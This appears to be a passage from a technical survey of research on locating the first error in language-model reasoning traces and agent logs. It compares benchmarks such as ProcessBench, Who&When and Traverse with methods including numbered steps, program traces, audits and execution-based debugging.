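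In February 2026, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* reported a retest with reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's o3 located 64.3% to 92.0% of first errors, depending on the task, compared with 17.1% to 62.3% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figures match Tyen and colleagues' results with the whole-trace prompt, which was GPT-4's weakest overall, so the table also shows its best score from their three prompts. The third prompt had the model reason about each step before judging it.

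| Task | Average steps | GPT-4, whole trace (%) | GPT-4, best prompt (%) | o3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 35.0 | 44.3 | 64.3 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 62.3 | 90.7 | 92.0 |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 40.7 | 67.7 | 82.7 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 5.0 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 91.0 |
| Dyck languages | 24.5 | 17.1 | 44.3 | 88.7 |

For shuffled objects, the difference between GPT-4 and o3 nearly disappears once GPT-4 reasons about each step. For arithmetic and brackets, GPT-4 scores about half as high as o3 even with the best prompt, so the newer model is better at finding these errors.

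The claim that language models cannot find reasoning errors is therefore out of date for this kind of trace. The traces have not changed since 2023, so the earlier failures came from the models and prompts, not from anything hidden by the prose. Length did not decide the results either, since o3 did much better on the bracket traces than on the word-sorting traces, which are half as long. But most of the traces are short, all of them are already split into steps, and Tyen and colleagues call the tasks artificial.

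### ProcessBench and deeper chains of reasoning

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers harder material, with 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems ranging from grade-school exercises to Olympiad questions. Some models started new paragraphs far more often than others, so the researchers used a language model to divide the solutions again into more even steps. Three experts with doctoral-level training then marked the earliest error in each solution, and up to two more joined them if they disagreed. The researchers dropped the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed, so ProcessBench scores apply only to errors whose location experts can agree on.

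The labels also show that a correct final answer does not guarantee correct steps. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school problems, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set.

ProcessBench combines accuracy on flawed solutions, *a*, with accuracy on flawless ones, *b*, in a single score:

`F1 = 2ab / (a + b)`

A model that always reports "no error" therefore scores zero.

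Wang and colleagues distinguish the step where an error enters from the step where it shows. They tested their method on the 400 solutions to grade-school problems in ProcessBench. Using it, four models located the first error in 68.1% to 80.7% of the flawed solutions, compared with 45.9% to 80.7% when they read the whole solution and gave one verdict. The strongest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, did no better on flawed solutions with the method, but its accuracy on flawless ones rose from 79.3% to 95.3%.

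The method first finds an inconsistency in the reasoning. It then lists up to five steps that might be responsible, rewrites each one, and checks whether the inconsistency goes away. Removing this last stage for one model lowered accuracy on flawed solutions from 68.1% to 44.9%. Evidently, even in grade-school mathematics, the error often began somewhere other than where the inconsistency was found.

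The same method did much worse on medical reasoning with planted errors, locating 27.1% to 42.2% of them. A reader can check a line of arithmetic by recomputing it, but Wang and colleagues point out that a medical statement can be plausible by itself even when an earlier decision has misdirected the diagnosis.

Wang and colleagues also varied the depth of a single task, in which each layer of sums depends on the layer before. With Llama 3.3 70B, their method's score fell from 98.4% at depth 2 to 56.5% at depth 8. A simpler method, which checks each block only against what came before it, fell from 99.4% to 46.6%. Because the type of problem stays the same, these results are better evidence than any comparison between benchmarks that depth makes localisation harder. They leave longer reasoning traces to future work, so the best evidence on very long records comes from agent logs.

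### Why an early error is hard to tell from its consequences

Steps that follow an error are hard to judge. ProcessBench gives the example of a step that finds x = 2 when x should be 3. If the next step is 5x = 10, it follows correctly from x = 2, but a correct solution would have 15 there. The annotators of both BIG-Bench Mistake and ProcessBench marked only the first error, so they did not have to judge such steps.

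In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead had people label every step as correct, neutral or wrong. The dataset has 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs in which agents answered questions or carried out requests by calling tools. The neutral label covers reasonable exploration that leads nowhere, such as opening a link that turns out to be dead. After an error, every step that depends on it also counts as wrong until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated.

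Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as judges. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview in its thinking mode, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8% of runs. (A run without errors counts as a success if the judge finds none.) They suggest that an early mistake causes later ones, and that a judge can recognise the later steps as wrong more easily than it can find the original mistake.

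This gap can easily arise from how the two scores are calculated. Suppose an agent makes an error at step 3 of a ten-step run and never corrects it, so that steps 3 to 10 are all wrong. A judge that marks only steps 5 to 10 as wrong gets eight of the ten labels right, scoring 80% on steps, but gets no credit for finding the first error. Judges in the study were also biased towards labelling steps as correct, which would tend to make them mark the first error too late.

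The gap between scores on steps and on first errors was wider for harder tasks. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the non-thinking version of the same Gemini model scored 76.7% on steps and 70.0% on first errors. On GAIA, which requires more open-ended research, it scored 73.8% on steps but only 53.2% on first errors, the score that matters for repair.

### Who&When and Traverse

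*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey, contrasts traditional programs, which throw an exception at the point of failure, with agents, which can fail silently because of a bad decision many steps earlier. Executable plans for word problems seldom crash, however, so they can also be wrong without throwing an exception. An agent's log is still harder to search for errors, because it is usually much longer than such a plan and much of it is conversation and web pages.

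*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark built from 184 logs of failed runs by 127 systems in which several agents with different roles take turns. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. People designed the remaining system, Magentic-One, by hand, and its logs have up to 130 steps.

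The task is to find the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake at step *t*, replace it with a correct action, keep everything before it, and let the later steps follow correctly. If τ′ is the resulting run, the mistake is decisive when

`Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0`

ProcessBench, by contrast, counts the earliest error even if it did not make the final answer wrong, so the two kinds of score measure success at different tasks.

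Three experts read the logs to find the decisive mistake in each. Several agents often made mistakes in the same run, so the experts had to judge which one was serious enough to matter. They sometimes visited the websites an agent had used to see whether it had overlooked something. They spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the best method for finding the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for finding the decisive step was right in 14.2%. Reading the whole log at once was better for identifying the agent, while going through it one step at a time was better for identifying the step. On the short logs, a judge that read the whole log at once found the decisive step about 13% of the time, worse than random guessing (19.1%). On logs of more than 90 steps, every method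 scored close to zero.

Newer models do better without any special method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra found the decisive step in 52.4% of the short logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the Magentic-One logs, with 39.3%. The 39.3% is a rough figure because the test seems to have used only 28 Magentic-One logs (all the scores on them are multiples of 1/28), so a single log changes a score by 3.6 points.

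In the same study, the researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to pick out the failing step using small open models. When asked directly, Qwen 7B named the right step in at most 14.3% of the short logs, but a probe on the same model found it in 47.6%. The models' activations may therefore contain more information about the error than their answers do. However, the researchers trained the probe on labelled logs from the same benchmark, so it may also have learned where mistakes usually occur.

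The logs in Who&When mostly record agents looking up answers to questions. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim et al., 2026) introduces Traverse, a benchmark built from 1,423 runs in software engineering, terminal use and bioinformatics. The software and terminal runs average around 30 steps, and some runs have as many as 200. People marked the first mistake in each failed run, counting only decisions that changed something, were wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from any path to a solution.

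Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models as judges. The best located the exact first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. But judges were often close. GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 21.9% of the software runs and came within three steps in 48.7%. An answer within three steps may be enough for a person willing to read seven steps, but not for a system that automatically resumes from the named step.

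They also report that models detect failure much more easily than they locate it. They measure detection with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged runs that really failed) and recall (the share of failed runs that were flagged). The best judge scored 69.9% on software runs and 88.2% on terminal runs. But 51% of the software runs and 75% of the terminal runs had failed, so flagging every run without reading its log would have scored 67.5% and 85.7%, not much worse than the best judge. The judges were more clearly useful on the bioinformatics runs, where the best score was 80.0% and flagging every run would have scored 54.3%.

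In the Traverse labels, errors tend to cluster. In software work, the agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. An early error may lead the agent to make new mistakes, or some stretches of a task may be hard enough to produce several in a row. Either way, the first mistake often has others near it that a judge could pick instead. The end of the log gives little help in finding the first mistake, because the last step looked correct in 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs.

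About 43% of failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single turning point. Rahman and colleagues exclude these runs from their analysis of first mistakes, and identifying first mistakes perfectly would still not explain these failures.

Yet training can improve localisation in logs. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on labelled runs, and it located first mistakes more accurately than the far larger judges. It also did so in bioinformatics, which its training did not include. Low scores on agent logs therefore depend as much on what general-purpose models have learned to do as on the logs themselves.

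### Rebuilding the dependencies between steps

A judge that reads a log from top to bottom has to work out which earlier messages each step relied on. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes this a separate task. First, a model identifies the conventions of the log, such as which message answers which request, and an ordinary program uses these conventions to link the steps. The model then adds a link wherever a later step uses earlier content, for example when a calculation uses a number from a web search. Next, it marks suspicious steps, traces where their information came from, and checks whether later steps carried the error forward or corrected it. Finally, it compares the suspicious steps and picks the decisive one.

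In one Who&When log, an agent retrieves a table of top films at step 12, and another agent compares it with a second ranking at step 16. The answer given at step 19 is that the two top tens share five films, but they share six. Someone who saw only the wrong total might blame the search at step 12 or the count at step 19. Reading the three steps together shows that the table correctly listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but at step 16 the agent left that film out and used the eleventh film instead.

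With the model GLM-5.2, DeFA found the exact decisive step in 52.7% of the Who&When logs. The best competing method reached 43.5% with the same model, and a single reading of the whole log reached 17.9%. DeFA also splits long logs into segments and makes more model calls, so its advantage could have several causes. A more informative experiment removed only the links that show how the error spread, keeping the candidate steps and the evidence about them. Accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

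*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach but also labels each link. One label marks a step that builds on an earlier one. If the earlier step was already wrong, the blame passes back to it. Other labels mark corrections and dead ends. A dead end is a step whose output no later step uses, and the method normally drops it from the search. On Who&When, FALAT found the decisive step in up to 46.0% of the short logs and 29.1% of the Magentic-One logs.

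Both methods must infer the links between steps, which are explicit in a program's variable names. Removing a dead end is much like program slicing. DeFA relies on a model's interpretation of the log for these links, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that missing or mistaken links can lead to the wrong step being identified. On logs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA's accuracy was only 17.2%.

This supports the argument for code only indirectly. The experiment removed DeFA's links along with their written explanations of how each error affected the outcome. Variable names offer no such explanation, so they might help a judge less. Neither study tested the same tasks with agents that wrote their reasoning as programs.

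Code would probably have prevented the film error. If the agent had stored both tables as variables and computed the overlap, an interpreter would have taken the first ten rows of each without skipping any. But explicit dependencies can still be wrong, as in Fault B, and a complete list of dependencies would include the wrong one without marking it as wrong.

An agent that writes code over many turns also leaves some dependencies unstated. It may run one script, read the printed result, and type a number from it into the next script. The variables in that script show where the other values came from, but not the typed number, so anyone tracing an error back through that number has to search the log for its source, as DeFA does.

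## How much of the benefit comes from step structure alone

Two of the five reasons why Fault B is easier to find in code do not depend on an interpreter. A model can also write prose in numbered steps, which marks where each step begins and ends, and name the inputs each step uses. Several experiments test how much this structure helps when no interpreter runs the steps. This structure makes errors easier to locate and lets a simple program detect a missing step. But the model still fills in every value itself and may use information that the step does not list.

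### Numbered steps and joined-up text

Samanta and colleagues tested numbered steps with a method they call Thought-ICS (Iterative Correction Sampling of Thoughts). The prompt instructs the model to write one step per paragraph, such as a single calculation or deduction. The model stops at every paragraph break, and the system prompts it for the next step. If the final answer is wrong, the same model has to identify the first wrong step. The system deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there. This process can repeat up to ten times.

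For comparison, they joined the steps of the same solutions into one continuous text. The model answers with a step number when the steps are numbered, but with the joined text it has to quote the faulty passage word for word, and a program searches the solution for the quotation. The two prompts are otherwise worded almost identically, and in both the model has to find where the error originates, not where it becomes visible. Since both versions contain the same text, neither has easier errors.

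The experiment used eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters and six question sets in mathematics, science and common sense. Overall, the chosen location left a clean prefix in 65.5% of cases with numbered steps and 47.5% with joined text. Across models, the rate ranged from 36% to 90% with numbered steps and from 17% to 67% with joined text.

Most of this gap comes from the quoting. With joined text, 26.9% of attempts gave no usable location, typically because the program couldn't find the quotation in the solution, compared with 0.8% with numbered steps. On solutions where both versions gave a usable location, the numbered steps left a clean prefix about 68% of the time and the joined text about 65%. The results for individual models show the same pattern. In the table, a location is too late if it comes after the reference step, and final accuracy covers all six sets of questions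 after the corrections.

| Model | Unusable locations, joined text (%) | Too late, numbered / joined (%) | Final accuracy, numbered / joined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 46 | 49 / 39 | 56.9 / 44.8 |
| LLaMA 8B | 19 | 38 / 40 | 63.0 / 56.5 |
| LLaMA 70B | 5 | 33 / 29 | 77.2 / 75.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 58 | 66 / 62 | 64.6 / 54.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 18 | 30 / 45 | 74.8 / 73.0 |
| Qwen 32B | 11 | 31 / 39 | 75.6 / 74.6 |
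| GPT-OSS 20B | 31 | 16 / 17 | 79.8 / 74.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21 | 8 / 15 | 83.3 / 80.0 |

Numbering the steps improved final accuracy most for LLaMA 3B and Qwen 7B, whose quotations failed about half the time. It made little difference for LLaMA 70B and Qwen 32B, which usually quoted correctly. Three of the larger models (Qwen 14B, Qwen 32B and GPT-OSS 120B) also placed the error too late less often when steps were numbered, so numbering seems to have improved their judgement of where the error was. For the other five models, the change in how often they placed it too late was small enough to be chance.

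Numbering therefore helps mainly by giving a reliable way to refer to each step. This matters for an automatic system, which has to find a sentence before it can cut the solution there. It may matter much less for a person, who would usually recognise a slightly misquoted sentence.

Samanta and colleagues argue that it helps for the model to choose the step boundaries while it writes. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the joined text was also written step by step. Testing it would also require splitting ordinary prose into numbered pieces after it was written. The experiment also didn't include executable plans, so it doesn't compare numbered prose with executed code on the same problems.

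Another limitation is that the reference step comes from a consensus of three Claude models, not from people. Mistakes in it should affect both versions similarly, because both use the same reference. Samanta and colleagues therefore present the rates as a comparison between the two versions, not as measures of absolute accuracy.

### What a correct location is worth

With numbered steps, new attempts that started from an error-free prefix reached the right answer 2.7 times as often as those whose prefix still contained the error. In one example, Qwen 32B had to find the distance between two parallel lines in space, and in step 3 it used a method that doesn't give this distance. It first marked step 4 as the error, so the system kept step 3, and the new attempt used the same method and reached another wrong answer. The model then marked step 3 as the error. With that step removed, it used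 a correct formula and found the correct distance, 7.

The 2.7 may overstate the value of a correct location. Models probably find errors more often in easier problems, which they are also more likely to solve on a second attempt. A fairer test compares different ways of choosing the restart point. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison, made while training models. In one method, the model restarts a failed solution from a random step. In another, it restarts from the step it identifies as the first error. In both, the model learns from which of the new attempts succeed. Although the model's guesses at the error were imperfect, restarting from them consistently gave better results than restarting from a random step, and on coding problems the model learned two to three times faster.

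These results also depend on knowing that the answer is wrong. Numbered steps help a model locate an error, but it must first detect that there is one. When an answer key identified the wrong answers, Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. When the models had to decide for themselves which answers to correct, the best version of the method gained 6.1 points on average, and the models recognised only 59% of their wrong first answers.

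### How Program Trace Prompting names the steps

Numbers mark the steps but don't show which earlier results a step uses. Cohen and Cohen's method, Program Trace Prompting, adds this information in semi-structured traces.

To build a prompt, someone writes a small Python program that works only for the prompt's few example questions. Cohen and Cohen call it a mock, after the stand-in components that programmers use in testing. In the sports task, for instance, the function `sport_for` looks up its answer in a short list made for those examples. The mock prints a trace of every function call, with its inputs and output. The prompt contains these traces and a description of each function, but none of the code. The model then receives a new question and must predict the trace that the full program would print. In many cases nobody could write that program. For example, no ordinary Python function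 could return the sport of every athlete.

Cohen and Cohen tested the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks. The Claude model they developed the prompts for answered 86.4% of questions correctly with program traces and 85.5% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompts. Over 99% of its function calls had the right form, so other software could read the traces reliably. Several smaller models lost accuracy with the new format. A strong model can therefore adopt the structure with little loss of accuracy, but a weaker one may make more errors because of it.

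### How many errors are local

Since the traces name every step, Cohen and Cohen could count how often the error lay inside a step (local) or in the choice or connection of steps (non-local). They read 690 traces, 30 from each task, and 81 of the traces ended in a wrong answer. They found a local error in 63 of those 81 (77.8%) and classed the other 18 (22.2%) as non-local.

These figures depend on how the traces were labelled. The annotators marked the first step with a clearly wrong output, and called the error non-local only if they found no such step. A trace with both kinds of error therefore counts as local, so non-local errors may occur in more than 22.2% of the wrong traces. But a subtle local error that the annotators overlooked would count as non-local, which would inflate the figure.

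Fifteen of the 18 non-local errors came from three tasks: closing brackets, naming geometric shapes, and telling valid arguments from fallacies. To explain this, Cohen and Cohen stripped the inputs and outputs from the traces, leaving only the sequence of step names. This sequence is the same for every question in some tasks but varies a good deal in others, where the model has to work out from a few examples which step comes next. They measured this variety as entropy, the same quantity that Adnan and Kuhn use for uncertainty about a fault's location. Tasks with more varied sequences had more non-local errors (a correlation of 0.51), while the number of steps was almost uncorrelated with these errors (0.04). However, word sorting, the task with the most varied sequences, had no non-local errors.

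A checker who compares each step's output with its stated inputs could in principle find the 63 local errors without understanding the whole solution. To find the other 18, the checker must also know which steps the solution needs and what inputs each should receive. Cohen and Cohen report that even careful human annotators find non-local errors hard to detect. Their finding, which concerns people and not models, suggests that writing out a step's inputs does not make a wrong input obvious to a reader.

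### When a step uses inputs it does not list

Checking a step against its stated inputs works only if the step is modular, which means that the rest of the trace has no further influence on its output. If F_i is the name of step *i*, X_i its stated inputs and Y_i its output, Cohen and Cohen write this condition as

`P(Y_i | F_i, X_i) = P(Y_i | F_1…F_i, X_1…X_i, Y_1…Y_(i−1))`

An experiment with the sport task shows how easily a model can use information from outside a step's stated inputs. The first of the two sports was removed from the inputs of the comparison step, `consistent_sports`. When the model ran this broken step as part of an ordinary trace, it still answered 187 of 190 test questions correctly, compared with 185 with the original step.

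The missing sport was still in the text as the output of an earlier step, so the model could use it. The model was in effect comparing two sports while listing only one, even though the trace looked like a chain of separate function calls.

Final answers stayed almost as accurate even when the model had to run the broken step in isolation, because it often added another comparison later. These additions lengthened the average trace from 4.30 steps to 4.65. The researchers therefore recommend checking the number and order of steps, as well as the final answer, when testing whether a step is modular.

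They tested other steps the same way, comparing whole traces before and after replacing a step's output with one produced in isolation. Among 25 steps from language tasks, replacing the output changed the traces significantly for three, and one of those changes may have come from the way the model resumed an interrupted trace. Among seven steps from more algorithmic tasks, they judged one non-modular and another probably non-modular, while three were unclear. Hidden inputs therefore seem uncommon in most of these tasks, although a step that passes the test may still have one.

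Models also carry out steps less accurately in isolation. For 16 steps whose correct output a program could compute, the model was right 97.5% of the time within a full trace and 91.0% when it performed the step alone. Accuracy was no higher in isolation for any of the 16. The surrounding text may supply useful information that the step doesn't list, or isolated steps may be an unfamiliar kind of request for the model.

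### Why an interpreter prevents hidden inputs

The broken step would fail at once in an ordinary program. Suppose someone writes it like this:

```python
def consistent_sports(second_sport):
    return first_sport == second_sport
```

Python stops with an error when it reaches the second line, unless `first_sport` is defined elsewhere in the program. If it is, the function can use that value, so an interpreter doesn't guarantee that every function is modular. But the interpreter uses an earlier value only where the code refers to it, so a reader or a slicing tool can find the dependency by looking for the name `first_sport`.

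Fault B shows why this matters when searching for an error. In the executable plan, line 5 multiplies `sold_full` by `price_rest`, so the result has to be 25 × 4 = 100. In a semi-structured trace, the model might list 25 and 4 as the inputs but output 60, because it had read earlier that 15 notebooks remained. A reader checking the trace would flag this step, even though the final profit would be correct. Or the model might list the correct inputs, 15 and 4, but output 100 because it had used the 25 from an earlier step. The reader would see that 15 × 4 is not 100, but could not tell whether the model had miscalculated or used the wrong number.

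### Auditing a trace for missing steps

The list of steps in a trace can be useful even if the trace's inputs are unreliable. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write semi-structured traces without examples in the prompt. They first trained it on traces written by Claude models, then rewarded it for correct answers in the right format. It averaged 59.9% across ten benchmarks, compared with 59.1% for the same model trained in the same way to reason in ordinary prose.

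The main test used medical calculations. The model receives a note about a patient and either a formula or a set of rules, such as one that adds a point to a risk score if the patient is over a certain age. It has to find the relevant values in the note and compute the result. In the rule-based task, the trace begins with a step called `analyze_input`, which lists the rules. A later step should evaluate each rule.

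An audit is a small program that checks a property of the trace. Leng and colleagues convert each trace into a table with the name, inputs and output of each step, and then query the table. To check whether the model skipped a rule, the audit compares the number of evaluation steps with the length of the list from `analyze_input`. This check requires no medical knowledge. Most of the audits examine only the form of the trace, but a few use Python to recompute arithmetic.

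| Task | What the audit checks | Traces that fail (%) | Correct answers when it fails (%) | Correct answers when it passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | One evaluation step for each rule | 14.0 | 21 | 47 |
| Rules | One data lookup for each rule | 13.2 | 22 | 46 |
| Rules | Results of the rules added correctly | 20.3 | 26 | 48 |
| Formulas | Result in the expected format | 22.0 | 77 | 86 |
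| Formulas | Arithmetic exactly correct | 49.0 | 84 | 83 |

Skipping a rule was associated with a drop in accuracy from 47% to 21%. Inexact arithmetic in the formulas made no difference to accuracy, although almost half of the traces contained it. This is probably because the benchmark accepts any number within a set tolerance of the correct answer, whereas the audit requires exact equality. A trace that rounds an intermediate value therefore fails the audit but can still earn full marks. Missing a rule matters more because a medical score is often a small whole number that a single rule can change.

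An omitted step has no line number to report. The skipped-rule audit can still detect that a rule is missing because the trace lists the rules at the start, and a further query could identify which one. An executable plan would avoid many of these omissions, since a loop over the list evaluates every rule. Neither the audit nor the loop helps if the model leaves a rule off the list.

But audits find only some of the errors. In the rule-based task, more than half of the traces that passed the skipped-rule audit still had a wrong answer. Based on the percentages in the table, that audit flags only about a fifth of all wrong answers. Some of the traces it flags may have failed for other reasons, since a long list of rules gives a model more chances both to skip a rule and to misread the patient's note. People also have to write the audits by hand for each task.

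Leng and colleagues therefore tried an automatic alternative, the typicality audit. It learns which sequences of step names are common in a task and flags unusual ones. In the rule-based task, under one version of the audit, 57% of the most typical third of traces had correct answers, compared with 32% of the least typical third. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, however, typical traces in the same task were no more accurate than unusual ones. This kind of audit also doesn't locate errors. It shows that the order of steps is unusual, but someone still has to check whether anything is wrong.

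Audits can be useful even when the answer is right. Leng and colleagues give an example in which the model skips one rule and applies another to the wrong measurement, but still reaches the correct result. Training that rewards only correct answers would reinforce this reasoning, and the same mistakes could produce a wrong answer for another patient.

### Values that a model fills in

How often the values in a semi-structured trace are wrong depends on how well a model can work through code without running it.

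In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models from 2025 on 427 correct Python programs. They gave each model a program and an input, and asked it to reason through the run and predict the outcome. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the source of the programs and the kind of input. Models were less accurate on unusual inputs, such as empty strings or very large numbers, than on ordinary ones.

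For each wrong prediction, Abdollahi and colleagues compared the model's reasoning with the actual run and marked the first statement where the two differed. The largest share were basic statements, such as assigning a value to a variable or adding to a total. They sorted the errors into nine types. Just under half were computation errors. Others included skipping statements, evaluating a condition wrongly, choosing the wrong part of a list and misreading the input.

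An interpreter would have avoided the following three errors. In one case, a model calculated 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8, which made later values that depended on this result wrong too. In another, it counted 96 items in a list of 100. In a third, every step was right and led to the correct text, "aaayyyaba", but the model wrote "aaayyyaab" as its final answer.

It was also hard to predict which programs models would get wrong. Those programs were simpler on average than the ones models got right, with 2.78 independent paths through the code compared with 4.10. The number of lines made no significant difference. Even a short, simple trace is therefore not safe to accept without checking its values.

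Abdollahi and colleagues tested whether correcting one value would be enough to correct the outcome. For each of 439 computation errors, they ran the miscalculated expression in Python and gave the model the true value and the correct reasoning up to that point. The model then reached the right outcome in 258 cases. In the others, it sometimes failed to use the new value, made another mistake later or had a separate problem, such as a misunderstood loop. This limits how much an execution trace can help a model that has to continue the reasoning itself. With an executable plan, the interpreter also carries out all the later steps.

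### Checking individual steps with an outside program

Between a trace that a model fills in and a fully executed plan, there are systems that check some of the steps by machine. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, did this for tasks such as finding a route through a maze. The model writes its plan as a program trace, with steps that state which moves are possible from a given square. A simulator then plays out the moves from the start and stops at the first illegal one, such as a step through a wall. If a_i is the *i*-th move and A(s_i) is the set of legal moves from the square reached by then, the location is

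`i* = min { i : a_i is not in A(s_i) }`

This has the same form as the usual definition of a first error, but the simulator can apply it without anyone judging the reasoning. The simulator stops at the first illegal move because the model's position is undefined once it has walked through a wall, so later moves can't be checked for legality.

Kumar and Cohen used these locations to improve the prompt. For each failed step, they added a one-line example with the correct output, such as the legal moves from square (3, 4). After 60 training problems, they stopped adding corrections and tested the model on new problems without the simulator. On a small grid with two rooms, 89% of its plans contained only legal moves, compared with 40% for the trace format without corrections and 59% for the best competing method.

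This improvement did not require the program-like format. In a maze test with another model, Kumar and Cohen wrote the same corrections as plain sentences and added them to an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. The share of legal plans rose from 26% to 63% when the prompt included a map, and from 4% to 55% when it did not. Corrections in the trace format gave 59% with a map and 32% without one. Prose therefore did at least as well, provided that a simulator had found the failed steps. Kumar and Cohen still prefer traces because a program can reliably find where each correction belongs.

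With a map, corrections of the first error gave 59% legal plans and examples from randomly chosen steps gave 52%, a difference that could be chance with 100 mazes in each test. Without a map, the gap was much larger, at 32% against 8%, and corrections of the last error gave 24%. When the model lacks other information about the maze, it evidently helps to know which steps it gets wrong, though not necessarily the first one.

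A check for legal moves also misses plans that follow the rules but don't reach the goal. In one maze test without a map, 57% of plans were legal but only 27% reached the goal. Legal plans that fail resemble a non-local error, since each move is acceptable by itself and the fault is in the choice of route.

A simulator can check every move in a maze because a maze has exact rules. Most prose reasoning has no such rules, so it has to be translated before a program can check it. *VeryTrace* (2026) describes a system in which a language model translates finished prose reasoning into a small formal language. Arithmetic, comparisons and tests of set membership become expressions that a program can evaluate, and language models judge the steps that can't be written this way. If the system finds an error, it sends the reasoning back to the original model with a diagnosis of the failed step.

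The system translates in two stages, extracting the facts and constraints from the question separately from the reasoning. A translator that already has the reasoning in its input may overlook errors by keeping its translation consistent with that reasoning. Experiments in *VeryTrace* suggest that this separation helps with mathematical problems and longer chains of reasoning.

This design could catch Fault C, the misread discount, if the translator interprets the question correctly. It would then record that the remaining notebooks cost $1 less than $5, which conflicts with the trace's price of $1. If the translator also takes "$1 off" to mean a price of $1, there is no conflict and the check misses the error. Translation can also introduce new errors, so a check may fail because a step that was correct in the prose was translated incorrectly.

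## When runtime values help to repair a faulty plan

Finding a fault is useful in practice if it makes the next attempt more likely to succeed. A second attempt may succeed anyway, so a fair test compares repair with new attempts that start from scratch and use about as much compute.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) makes this comparison for the simplest kind of repair, in which the model sees only its failed program and the error message. The tasks were the 164 short Python exercises in HumanEval, which come with tests that a correct program has to pass. Each of four models attempted the exercises in two ways. It wrote one program and repaired it up to four times, and it separately wrote five independent programs, at least one of which had to pass. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, solved five fewer exercises with repair than with independent programs. Qwen3 32B solved the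 same number both ways, and the other two models solved four and six more with repair. Differences this small could be chance. Arimbur also notes that the models wrote the independent programs at a more random setting, so the error messages weren't the only difference between the two methods.

How often repair worked depended on the kind of failure. Across seven models, it fixed about 77% of the programs that used an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran to the end and returned a wrong answer. Programmers call the second kind an assertion failure because the output doesn't equal the value that the test asserts. The error message may show the wrong output but not how the program arrived at it, so recorded values could help most with these failures.

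### Checking values block by block

Zhong, Wang and Shang (2024), in *Debug like a Human*, tested whether recorded values improve repair. Their debugger, LDB, runs a program on a test it fails and has a model judge each basic block from its recorded values. The model then uses these judgments to rewrite the program. This repeats for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the program passes the tests the model can see. The final program counts as correct if it passes separate hidden tests.

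In one exercise, a function must report whether a list is in ascending order, and also return `False` if any number has more than one duplicate. The first program returned `False` for the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, although one duplicate is allowed. The recorded values show that the order check passed and the last block returned `False`. The model marked that block as wrong and changed its condition from `lst.count(x) > 1` to `lst.count(x) > 2`. It found the block from the values, but it could only tell that the block was wrong from the task description.

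With GPT-3.5, LDB raised accuracy on HumanEval from 73.8% to 82.9% in ten rounds. When the model instead wrote new programs until one passed the visible tests, accuracy reached 76.2% in ten rounds. The two methods didn't use the same number of model calls, because an LDB round takes at least two, one to judge the blocks and one to rewrite the program. But new programs brought no improvement after the seventh round, so a few more would probably not have raised accuracy to LDB's level.

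A second control shows how much of this gain came from the recorded values. In Self-Debugging, an earlier method, the model explains its own program line by line or works through the run without an interpreter. These two versions reached 81.1% and 80.5%. LDB beat the better version in all nine combinations of model and benchmark that Zhong and colleagues tested, but only by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Most of the gain over writing new programs therefore came from having the model examine the failed program closely, and the recorded values added a little more.

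The size of the code unit also mattered. Recording values after every line gave 80.5%, and only after each function gave 79.9%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a single line often has too little meaning for a model to judge it. The differences come to four or five exercises, but they give some reason to doubt that the most precise location is always the easiest for a model to find.

### Training one model to find the fault and another to fix it

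LDB relies on a general model's ability to debug. Wu and colleagues instead trained VDebugger's critic and refiner on programs with known faults. They collected model-written programs that correctly answered a question about a picture, deleted a random part of each, and had a model fill the gap. Because the model usually filled it with working code, they blocked its most likely next word wherever it wasn't very confident. On counting questions, this raised the share of altered programs that gave a wrong answer from 3.7% to 38.9%. They ended up with about 47,700 pairs of right and wrong programs, each pair differing in one known place.

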